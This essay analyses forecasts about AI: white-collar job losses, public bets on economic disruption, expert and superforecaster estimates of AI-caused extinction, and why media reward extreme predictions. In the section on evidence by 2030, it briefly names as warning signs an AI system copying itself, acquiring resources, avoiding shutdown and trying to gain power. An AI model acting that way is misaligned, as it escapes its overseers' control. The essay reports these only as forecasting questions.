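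A later estimate looks worse for office workers. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US calculated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implied, as Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to companies hiring fewer people rather than to layoffs, and lists AI as a possible cause.

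McCrory's comparison could miss this pattern. But the decline began only five months after ChatGPT's release, when few companies could have replaced anyone with it. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom probably explain at least the early part of the decline. The size of the gap also depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. Even if all 1.5 million missing workers were unemployed, they would add only about 0.9 percentage points to the unemployment rate.

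### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people US employers lay off or dismiss each month. For unemployment to rise from 4% to 10%, about ten million more people would have to be out of work.

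The count could be too high, because executives can make their companies look modern by blaming layoffs on AI rather than on falling sales or careless hiring. Sophia Velastegui, formerly Microsoft's chief AI officer, told Axios that AI was becoming the convenient explanation for any cut in staff.

Velastegui also pointed out that AI is expensive and that layoffs can help pay for it. Meta dismissed nearly 8,000 people in 2026 after projecting at least $125 billion of capital spending on AI. Layoffs that free up money for computer chips are in one sense caused by AI, but they aren't evidence that AI can do the work of the people dismissed. If the spending doesn't pay off, the company may have to hire again.

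The count could also be too low. A company that fears a public backlash may not mention AI, and one that stops replacing people who leave has no layoffs to report. Goldman's figure is a count of what companies said, so it does not set an upper or lower limit on the jobs lost to AI.

### Scoring the warning

Amodei's window runs from May 2026 to May 2030, so more than three years of it remain. Suppose that in 2025 one person was certain unemployment would reach 10% during the window, with each of the 48 months equally likely, and another was certain it never would. The first person would have given an 88% chance that it would not have happened by November 2026, six months into the window, and the second would have given 100%. The likelihood ratio is only 1.14, so the fact that unemployment has not yet reached 10% is very weak evidence against the warning.

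The lack of a build-up is stronger evidence against the prediction. If AI were going to produce 10% unemployment within a few years, we would expect to see early signs in the most exposed occupations, but the only one so far is weaker hiring of young people. Amodei could still be right, because unemployment can rise quickly. It went from 5% to 10% in 22 months during the financial crisis that began in 2007, and reached almost 15% within two months during the pandemic.

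The other part of the warning is harder to assess, because no official statistic counts entry-level white-collar jobs. The closest measure is a 13% relative fall in employment among young workers in the most exposed occupations, which is far less than half. The two parts of the warning may also be inconsistent. Karger and colleagues use a narrow definition of white-collar work that covers about a fifth of the labour force. If a third of those jobs were entry-level and half of them disappeared, unemployment would rise by about three points, to 7%. Under a broader definition, it could exceed 10%.

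A scorer would also have to find out why unemployment rose. If it reaches 12% in 2029 because of a banking crisis, Amodei will have been right about the number but wrong about the cause. If it never reaches 10%, his score will depend on the probability he didn't give. A forecaster who gave that outcome a 20% chance would get a Brier score of 0.04, while one who gave it an 80% chance would get 0.64 (lower is better).

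Other forecasts can be checked sooner. *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*, a blog post, quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, as saying in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months, which means by August 2027 at the latest. McCrory wrote in July 2026 that he did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher within a year. "Noticeably" is vague, but if unemployment in the exposed occupations jumps by the summer of 2027, his forecast will have been wrong.

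### Economists who stated their conditions

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Each person estimated the probability of slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030, then forecast how the economy would respond to each.

In the extreme "rapid" scenario, AI outperforms every freelance software engineer, paralegal and customer service agent, robots can help in any home or factory, and both are as reliable as human labour and cost no more. The economists gave this scenario an average probability of 14%, and the superforecasters gave it 12.6%.

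The main question about jobs concerned the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was about 62% at the time. People who give up looking no longer count as unemployed, but they do lower the participation rate, so it captures the kind of lasting exclusion from work that Amodei fears.

| Group | Participation in 2050, all things considered | Participation in 2050 if AI progress is rapid |
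|---|---|---|
| Economists | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Much of the decline comes from an ageing population. Even under slow progress, the economists expected participation of 59.2%. The gap between that and 55% is about 4.2% of adults, or roughly 10 million lost jobs. The public forecast the smallest fall under rapid progress, which is surprising because in Pew's surveys the American public is much more worried about jobs than AI experts are.

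These effects are large, but much slower and smaller than those in Amodei's warning. Even under rapid progress, the median economist expected unemployment of only about 6% in 2030. The economists also expected white-collar work to stay at about 20% of the labour force. Because they expected participation to fall, this implies that the share of adults in white-collar jobs would fall by about a seventh by 2050. The superforecasters' answers imply a fall of about a third.

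The economists were much less certain than their median forecasts suggest. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' full ranges for rapid progress, they found about a one-in-seven chance that the participation rate would be below 45% in 2050, which would mean tens of millions of people leaving work. The experts surveyed also disagreed more about how very capable AI would affect the economy than about whether it would arrive.

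The economists expected modest effects mainly because new technologies spread slowly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. This argument from base rates could fail if AI can manage its own introduction into companies. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, though reweighting the answers to correct for this made little difference. Participants could win prizes for well-written reasons but not for accurate forecasts.

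The survey's advantage over Amodei's warning is that readers can dispute its parts separately. Someone who thinks the advances of 2026 put the chance of rapid progress well above 14% can raise that number and keep the economists' view of what would follow. A reader can also keep the 14% and revise the economists' view, if they think economists underestimate how fast AI will spread.

### The bet that deBoer and Alexander didn't make

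In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer, who doubts that AI will transform the economy, publicly offered Scott Alexander a $5,000 bet that the American economy would still be "normal" on February 14, 2029. In an extract that Kling quotes in *AI and the Economy*, deBoer said that judging the bet by economic statistics would prevent either side from changing the criteria later, as people can with vague terms like AGI.

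Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, a page on a prediction market, lists the 17 conditions. They include:

- unemployment of no more than 18%
- total output between 30% lower and 35% higher than in February 2026, after inflation
- a fall of no more than 35% in employment in professional and business services
- no occupational category losing half its jobs

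DeBoer had to be right about all 17. Alexander declined the date, saying that his median estimate for AGI was the early 2030s and that large economic effects might take a few more years. "If you want to make the same bet for 2036, I'm game," he wrote. DeBoer did not accept, and in the interview that TBPN Digest summarises, he accused AI's promoters of making extravagant claims and then extending their timelines when challenged.

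The accusation fits Alexander less well than it fits some executives. He helped write *AI 2027*, so deBoer had some reason to expect him to be more confident about 2029, but when it came out Alexander gave only about a 20% chance to events moving that fast. In *My AI Opinions*, posted in June 2026, he put the chance of AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027 and 50% by 2034. Once AI had that ability, he gave a 25% chance that it would be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within three years, and a 50% chance that this would take less than ten. If the two estimates are independent, the chance that AI has the ability by 2027 and is doing half of those jobs within three years is about 6%, and even then it might not reach half until 2030. Given those estimates, it was reasonable for him to refuse a bet on mass job losses by early 2029.

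The terms would also have made the result hard to interpret. Unemployment of 15% would have borne out Amodei's forecast, yet deBoer could still have won. A comment under Kling's post, evidently by deBoer, explains that he set the limit at 18% because the pandemic had recently pushed unemployment to about 15%, and he didn't want to lose because of a disaster unrelated to AI.

On the other hand, deBoer could have lost because of a small change. Kling noted that the condition about occupational categories might cover a tiny group that fell from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. The LessWrong user zeshen, in *zeshen's shortform*, sided with deBoer on everything except that condition. In February 2026, traders on Manifold gave deBoer a 61% chance of winning. They may have thought the chance of economic upheaval was lower than 39%, because deBoer would lose if any one condition failed. If each of 17 independent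 conditions has a 97% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is only 60%.

Other people did agree on terms for a bet. In *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$*, a 2025 forum post, one forecaster bet that American unemployment in 2027 would be below 8%. Manheim took the other side partly because he expected AI to advance quickly and partly because he feared a recession, so even if he wins, AI may not be what raised unemployment.

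*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records a larger bet made that August. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that real American output per person would grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other person staked $240,000 that it would not. At those odds, MacAskill's side should expect to profit only if the chance of such growth is above 20%. The stakes therefore imply a rough probability, which Amodei's warning lacked, but the bet is about growth, and either side could win with or without mass unemployment.

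## Can a prediction of human extinction be judged at all?

A prediction of human extinction can be judged only in part. MacAskill and Moll's bet on economic growth will have a winner by 2034, but if humanity died out, nobody would be left to collect on a bet or score the forecast. There are also no earlier human extinctions to count. Forecasters face no consequences for being wrong, and most adults who predict extinction by 2100 will be dead by then, as will most who say there is nothing to worry about.

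Scoring forecasts of human extinction would reveal nothing about the forecasters' skill, because anyone alive to calculate the Brier scores would record that extinction had not happened. The lowest forecast would always score best, so a person who had said 0% would beat one who had said 10%, even if humanity had survived by luck. People can still check how a forecaster arrived at a number, whether it is consistent with the forecaster's other estimates, and whether the events expected before a catastrophe are happening.

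### The case against using these numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept extinction forecasts as an academic exercise but don't want governments to rely on them. They argue that a government must give people a reason for restricting their freedom, and that a probability is a reason only if something supports it. They look for support in past cases, in models and in the forecaster's own judgement.

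Car insurers can estimate risk from past cases because drivers are much alike. For extinction caused by AI, forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparable cases. Narayanan and Kapoor think that none of these gives any information about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They concede that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but they consider extinction caused by AI far more unusual than the political events that forecasters usually handle.

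Models can estimate the risk from asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin the world's farming. Nobody has comparable data for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but that does not address whether people could control it.

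Forecasters are left to rely on judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". The middle half of the XPT's AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. One of their written reasons was that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, and the other never reports less than 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. If the two answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, they would need about a trillion questions before the exact forecaster had a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score.

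A better test would need far fewer questions. Suppose both forecasters answer the same 800 questions about events whose true chance is between 0 and 1%. One always says 1%, and the other gives the exact chance. About four of the events will happen, but the first forecaster expects eight, so the exact forecaster will get the better score about 95% of the time. Researchers can run tests like this because they know how often lightning or bee stings kill people. In the 2024 interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said that colleagues had begun such a test, and that some ways of asking seemed to produce more accurate answers than others.

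Researchers can detect a habit of exaggerating small risks, but someone who is good at estimating deaths from lightning may be bad at estimating the danger from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if a skilled election forecaster announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, nobody would start expecting them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, partly because some scoring rules impose an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to an event that then happens, so cautious forecasters round up. But nobody would be left to impose that penalty after human extinction. They acknowledge that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but set these aside on the grounds that people who want restrictions have the burden of proof. Who must justify a policy has no bearing on how large the risk is.

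### Deciding without a number

A government that refuses to estimate the risk of human extinction still has to act as if it were large or small. Karger observed that people in recent policy debates on AI and other threats to humanity often assume the risks are big enough to matter but rarely say so.

Suppose that delaying a powerful AI system would cause a million deaths, because new medicines would arrive later, but would reduce the chance of human extinction by a tenth of its current value. With 8 billion people alive, the delay would save more lives than it loses, on average, if the current chance of extinction is above 0.125%. A government that accepts the other figures but refuses the delay is acting as though the chance is lower than that.

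Narayanan and Kapoor make such assumptions too. They advise against restricting AI development and say restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a forecast about extinction. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, offered 15% as an optimist's estimate, they said this was about a thousand times too high, which puts their own limit near 0.015%. They want policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. One reader replied that if nobody knows the risk, the policies should also help if it is high.

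Their demand for a justification is still reasonable. In the example, a government would order the delay if it assumed a 3% risk but not if it assumed 0.03%, so the public could fairly ask why the government chose one figure over the other.

### What the tournament's forecasters said

Hadshar reports these median forecasts from the XPT, in which a catastrophe means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

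| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The superforecasters thought that nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The two groups disagreed much less about what to do. Both gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different threats to humanity.

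Four months of discussion brought the groups only a little closer. In their first, private forecasts, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.5% and the median AI expert put it at 6%. The experts' final figure was 3%, still about eight times the superforecasters' final figure. Karger thought that news during the tournament might explain some of the change.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when the outcome could not embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other people were. This fits the suggestion, but people who think AI's abilities are growing exponentially would also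 make more extreme forecasts for the distant future, because an exponential curve looks almost flat at first. Sceptics can look for confirming evidence too, since they face no more feedback than anyone else.

People who were less worried about extinction did better at reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting each other's answers. Among the fifth of AI experts who scored best, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 0.24%. But that group had five people, and nobody knows whether this skill is related to accuracy about events eighty years away. The superforecasters did better at the task because they predicted one another's answers well, which may only mean that they had often talked.

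### How the wording changed the answer

The public's forecasts depended heavily on how the researchers asked for them. In a survey of 912 college graduates that accompanied the tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' figure and the experts'. The researchers then showed the same people the known probabilities of ten events, such as dying from lightning (a lifetime chance of 1 in 300,000), and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

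The researchers had added the examples and changed the format at the same time, so it is unclear which mattered more. Karger said that when they removed the least likely examples, several people chose the lowest remaining number. Those people may have meant "as unlikely as anything on your list" rather than a particular probability.

The 2% was evidently not a considered estimate, but 1 in 30 million is also hard to take seriously, since it is less than a thousandth of the superforecasters' estimate for extinction from natural causes. When Karger gave the interview, nobody had repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. Many of the experts had already thought about the question, so their answers would probably change less, but even an effect a thousand times weaker could change a policy.

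A condition in a question can matter as much as the question's format. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience's median estimate was 70% after the Harvard event on existential risk. That estimate assumed that AI development went unimpeded, so it left out the chance that governments or companies would stop in time.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI. The 11 sceptics included nine superforecasters. The 11 "concerned" participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and by others in the Effective Altruism movement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and arguing, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The project defined an existential catastrophe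 as extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (at the start) | 0.10% | 25% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (at the end) | 0.12% | 20% |
| By 2100, AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
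| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Many of those who changed their forecasts said the arguments were not the reason. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed. The sceptics also expected AI to become powerful and dangerous, but centuries later than the other side did. They were more confident that society would respond and that killing every human would remain difficult even for an advanced AI.

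The two sides also started from different base rates. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned pointed out that many large mammals died out when humans, a more intelligent species, reached new continents. Both are facts about the past, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that forecasters have no basis for choosing between them.

The concerned gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. A commenter on the institute's summary thought this was unavoidable because anyone who predicts a break with precedent has to explain why it will happen. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them, and that failing to persuade good forecasters is a bad sign. The sceptics' forecasts also need explaining, because they thought AI would almost certainly surpass people at most mental work by 2100 but that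 people would remain in charge for another 350 years. The institute listed this gap among the questions for further research.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) similarly found that leading AI optimists and pessimists interviewed on Lex Fridman's podcast disagreed mainly about causes and predictions, not about morals. This is mildly encouraging, because evidence can change a prediction more easily than it can change someone's values.

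### Forecasts with conditions attached

A forecaster can make an untestable prediction more useful by tying it to something people will observe. In mid-2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe, as the XPT defined it, under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work.

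| Median expert's forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even LEAP's 10% is below the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave in 2022 without assuming rapid progress. But the XPT's figure came from 30 people and LEAP's panel is much larger, so the difference doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

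Nobody will ever observe a 10% chance. But by the end of 2030 people will know roughly how fast AI has progressed, and the forecast says how much that should matter. Ignoring the scenarios in between,

overall risk = chance of rapid progress × 10% + chance of slow progress × 2%.

Someone who gave rapid progress a 14% chance, the average among economists surveyed on a similar scenario, would put the overall risk at 3.1%. If progress then proved rapid, that person should raise their estimate to 10%. If they stayed at 3%, they would need to explain why, for example by pointing to a discovery that had made AI much easier to control.

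The check does not test the more important half of the forecast, which is how likely very capable AI is to cause a catastrophe. If such AI exists by 2030 and no catastrophe has happened, that will hardly show whether an expert who expected a 10% risk by 2100 was closer to the truth than one who expected 0.1%. It will only rule out some of the reasons for giving a low number. In the XPT's closing survey, for example, the median superforecaster's estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from about 0.2% to 1% when asked to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. Doubts about AI progress therefore explain some of the superforecasters' optimism, but even on that assumption they were far less worried than the experts, whose estimate rose from 2% to 6%.

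### The record of failed prophecies

People have wrongly predicted the end of the world for thousands of years. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected it in 1844, and the broadcaster Harold Camping predicted it for two dates in 2011. Critics often add AI warnings to this list of failed predictions.

The record of failed prophecies is a good reason to reject certainty, but a much weaker reason to reject a small probability. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from an unbroken run of failures, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After 100 failed prophecies, it gives the next one a 1 in 102 chance of coming true, or about 1%, which is between the XPT superforecasters' figure for AI extinction and the experts'. But the rule treats all prophecies as alike. Miller calculated his date from the Bible, so his failure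 counts against that method and is little evidence about a forecast based on experiments with software.

A history of false alarms shows that alarms carry little information. If people predict doom equally often whether or not it is near, a new prediction has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change a listener's estimate in either direction. Similarly, an alarm from a smoke detector that goes off at random is not evidence for or against a fire.

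People can only ever see predictions of human extinction fail, because nobody would be left to see one come true. Suppose there were 2,000 inhabited planets, half of them safe and half with a 10% chance of extinction every century. After ten centuries, about 350 of the dangerous planets would still have inhabitants, and their historians would find that every past prediction of extinction had failed, just as historians on the safe planets would. If historians on any surviving planet knew how many planets of each kind there had been, they could calculate that about 1,000 of the 1,350 survivors were safe, which would give their own planet a 74% chance of being safe. Philosophers disagree about how much people can infer from their own survival when they have only one planet to study.

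This problem mostly disappears when a disaster leaves survivors. If AI killed a tenth of humanity, the survivors could judge whether the forecast was right. The failed predictions of famine and oil shortages that Lewis listed are therefore fair evidence about how often experts exaggerate, because people would have been around to see them come true.

### Disasters that didn't happen because people expected them

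Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they might have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing this fault, known as Y2K. When January 1, 2000, passed with few serious failures, some people concluded the danger had been a hoax, while many engineers said the repairs had worked.

Both sides had some evidence. Italy, Russia and South Korea had prepared much less than the United States and also had little trouble, so some of the American spending was probably unnecessary. But those countries used software that foreign suppliers had already repaired, and some relied less on computers. The engineers' best evidence came from before the deadline, when they set the clocks on test machines forward to 2000 and watched programs fail.

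Without evidence of that kind, anyone can claim to have averted a disaster. A sect that prays for the world to be spared could claim credit for each day the world survives. Similarly, if someone warns about AI and no catastrophe follows, they need further evidence to show that the warning helped prevent one.

The same problem affects low forecasts. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that if people were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of dying from one would be almost zero, but people would still need to deflect them. Some XPT participants forecast a low risk from AI partly because they expected governments to regulate it and people to defend themselves. A politician who cites their forecasts as a reason not to regulate undermines one of the assumptions that made the forecasts low.

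### What could change a reasonable estimate by 2030

Narayanan and Kapoor approve of forecasting nearer events, such as AI's performance on realistic tasks or its economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on them. But it is hard to find near events that provide much evidence about extinction. The 22 participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's project searched for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was expected to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the two sides by only about 1.2 points.

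That question was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance and said such a finding would raise their estimate of an existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Without one, their estimate would fall only slightly, to about 0.09%, because they already thought the finding unlikely.

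People who do expect such a warning sign have to lower their estimate more if it doesn't appear. Suppose someone puts the risk at 20%, thinks there is a 50% chance that the sign will appear by 2030, and would raise their estimate to 30% if it did. To be consistent, they must lower it to 10% if it doesn't. Someone who would raise their estimate after bad news but never lower it after years without any is not treating the news as evidence. The same is true of a sceptic who says in advance that certain results would be worrying, then dismisses each one when it arrives.

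Other signs would affect the two sides differently. The concerned said they would learn most from progress in making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and also from a long war between major powers, which might drive governments to build AI faster. The sceptics gave more weight to new lethal technologies and to seeing AI systems try to gain power.

Neither side expected to learn much from most advances in AI's abilities. But LEAP's experts thought rapid progress would be about five times as dangerous as slow progress, so an unexpectedly fast advance should matter to them. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that in spring 2026 the median expert expected AI to reach 80% reliability by 2030 on software tasks that take a person eight hours, while the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. If AI reaches that level sooner, that would be a reason to give the rapid-progress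 scenario more weight.

Smaller AI disasters could supply part of the missing base rate, as small asteroids do for large ones. If AI causes an event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion by 2050, LEAP's experts give a 50% chance that it will happen by 2035. But fifty deaths caused by faulty software in a power grid would be weak evidence of whether an AI would resist being switched off. Such an event might also lower the later risk by frightening governments into acting.

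Government action is just as hard to interpret. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would block the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A block would show that governments can stop a dangerous product in time, which should lower the estimated risk of extinction, but it might also be the first public sign that a company had built such a product.

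## Why do extreme and confident forecasts get the most attention?

Journalists and audiences favour forecasters who tell a dramatic story without hedging, so people who want attention have a reason to forecast that way. The same thing happens with elections, wars and share prices. In the AI debate, people who are certain that AI will kill everyone or that it is harmless get attention, while someone who puts the chance of extinction at 15% gets little.

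### Twenty years of political forecasts

In the mid-1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose later research identified the superforecasters, began collecting experts' forecasts of political and economic events. By 2003 he had more than 82,000 predictions from 284 experts, according to WNYC Studios. The Long Now Foundation (2007) gives 28,000, and the two figures agree if each forecast consisted of three probabilities. Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, gives the example of a question about whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or higher. The expert divided ten points among the three outcomes according to how likely each seemed.

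Lehrer, a science writer who interviewed Tetlock, wrote that the experts on average picked the right answer out of three less than 33% of the time, which is no better than guessing. They were also too confident. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton), Tetlock said that when experts were 90% sure of something, it happened about 70% of the time. Forecasts like that have an average Brier score of 0.25 (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2²), which anyone can get by saying 50% every time. But Collins points out in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that the Berkeley undergraduates who answered for comparison did much worse than the experts.

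Years of experience, a doctorate or access to classified information made almost no difference to how accurately the experts forecast, but their way of thinking did. Tetlock borrowed an old distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing, and foxes, who know many. His hedgehogs applied a single idea to every question, while his foxes drew on several, put up with the contradictions, and forecast better. Hedgehogs can hold any opinion, and Tetlock's examples include a "doomster" who thinks environmental collapse is near and a "boomster" who expects the opposite.

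The better-known experts also made less accurate forecasts. Swedroe, in *Foxes More Right Than Hedgehogs*, calls fame the only predictor of accuracy, but that can't be right if foxes beat hedgehogs, because thinking style would then predict accuracy too. The New Yorker describes a looser connection, in which the pundits who give the most interesting interviews get more coverage, and being interesting is only weakly related to accuracy.

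Tetlock argues that the media select for confidence. A television producer, for example, might have to choose between two experts on Saudi Arabia. One is sure that fundamentalists will stage a coup within a couple of years. The other describes some sources of instability and some strong forces against change, and concludes that things will probably stay as they are. The producer will invite the first expert. On this account, the people who become famous were already overconfident, so fame need not have made them worse forecasters.

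Nobody has done a study like this on AI commentators, and the political results may not carry over. Swedroe also reports that optimists tended to be more accurate than pessimists, but the study covered the years in which the Cold War ended peacefully, and a worse two decades might have favoured the pessimists. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that people generally expect too much change in the short run and too little in the long run. That would count against both predictions of upheaval by 2027 and confident dismissals of any danger by 2100. But AI has already been an exception to the short-run half of this rule, because the XPT's forecasters expected too little change within three years.

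### A contest that pays for unlikely forecasts

Tetlock's hedgehogs seem to have believed what they said, but a forecaster with sensible private beliefs may also have a reason to predict something extreme. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models forecasters who all know the same odds and compete for publicity, which is shared only among those who turn out to be right.

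Suppose a hundred pundits all believe there is a 90% chance of a calm year on the stock market and a 10% chance of a crash. Each predicts one or the other, and those who are right split a prize equally. If five of them predict a crash, each has a 10% chance of winning a fifth of the prize, worth 2% of it on average. The other 95 each have a 90% chance of winning a ninety-fifth, worth about 0.95% of the prize on average.

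| Pundits predicting a crash | Expected winnings of each | Expected winnings of each pundit predicting calm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.0091 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.0095 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.0100 |
| 20 | 0.005 | 0.0113 |

Pundits therefore gain by switching to predicting a crash until ten of them are doing so. Those ten will go on television and predict a crash that each of them thinks has a 10% chance of happening.

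The group as a whole is still informative. Ten pundits in a hundred predict a crash, which matches the 10% chance of one. Laster and colleagues show that this holds generally when publicity is the only reward, because the number of people making each forecast settles in proportion to its probability. A viewer who could count all hundred pundits would learn the true odds, but a programme that invites one from each side makes the odds look even.

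If every pundit who was wrong had to pay a fine, fewer would predict a crash. A fine of about 1.3% of the prize is enough to cut the number from ten to five, and a fine of about 11% would deter even a lone pundit who stood to win the whole prize. Real forecasters rarely face such penalties because, as Laster and colleagues observe, the business press celebrates the winners of its forecasting surveys and has little reason to embarrass the losers, who might stop taking part.

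"Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts" examined 1,197 forecasts of American economic growth that 129 organisations had given to a newsletter over 20 years. Industrial companies use forecasts mainly for their own planning, so they need accuracy, while independent forecasters depend on publicity for business. On average, the companies' forecasts differed from the consensus by 0.37 percentage points and the independents' by 0.82. Over the whole period, the consensus was more accurate than all but one of the 38 organisations with records long enough to compare, so a forecaster who cared only about accuracy would have done well to stay close to it.

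Strategic exaggeration would produce this, but there are other explanations. Laster and colleagues suggest that forecasters may stray from the consensus because they are genuinely overconfident. People with unusual opinions may also be more likely to set up their own firms.

Ambition doesn't always push forecasts towards the extreme either. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) compares a contest like the one above with the ordinary wish to seem well informed. Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2%, but an economist has private data pointing to 4%. If the economist trusts the data and the general expectation equally, the honest forecast is 3%. In a winner-takes-all contest, the economist has a reason to announce more than 3%, because few rivals will share the prize if growth turns out high.

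An economist who mainly wants a good reputation has the opposite incentive. If the economist forecasts growth of 3%, clients who assume that forecasts are honest will infer that the data pointed to 4%. But the economist thinks 3% is more likely than 4%, and would look better informed if clients believed the data had pointed to 3%. Announcing 2.5% would lead them to believe that. Once clients expect this kind of shading, they can no longer tell exactly what data lie behind a forecast, so everyone's forecasts become less informative.

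Ottaviani and Sørensen cite studies of professional forecasts in which unusually high forecasts tended to turn out too high and unusually low ones too low, which fits the contest explanation better. Both incentives probably still affect what people say about AI. A commentator who needs subscribers is in something like a contest, while a government adviser or a salaried scientist may have more to lose by sounding strange.

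The contest model fits predictions of crashes and mass unemployment, because a person who is right about those can enjoy the credit, but it doesn't fit predictions of extinction, because nobody would be left to give any. Laster and colleagues discuss another idea that seems more useful for extinction, which they call the Rolodex hypothesis after the card files in which journalists kept phone numbers. A journalist who wants a range of views will call whoever reliably supplies the extreme ones, whether or not those views prove correct. A producer planning a debate about AI could get that range from Yampolskiy's 99% and Lewis's "nonsense", whatever each man's reasons for saying it.

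### One famous success

Audiences sometimes check a forecaster's record, but they tend to remember the most spectacular forecast in it. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. They found this pattern in two laboratory experiments and in forecasts published in the Wall Street Journal. According to Warwick Business School, where Denrell taught, the published forecasts were quarterly predictions of interest rates and inflation over three years, and the experts who had big successes by going against the consensus had the worst long-term records.

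Suppose the stock market crashes in one year out of 20. A careful forecaster predicts a crash in 20% of the years that have one and in 1% of the years that don't. A reckless forecaster tosses a coin every year to decide whether to predict a crash, and so has a 50% chance of predicting one when it comes. If there are equally many of both, about 71% of the people who predicted the crash will be coin-tossers. Yet over 20 years a coin-tosser is wrong about ten times and a careful forecaster about once.

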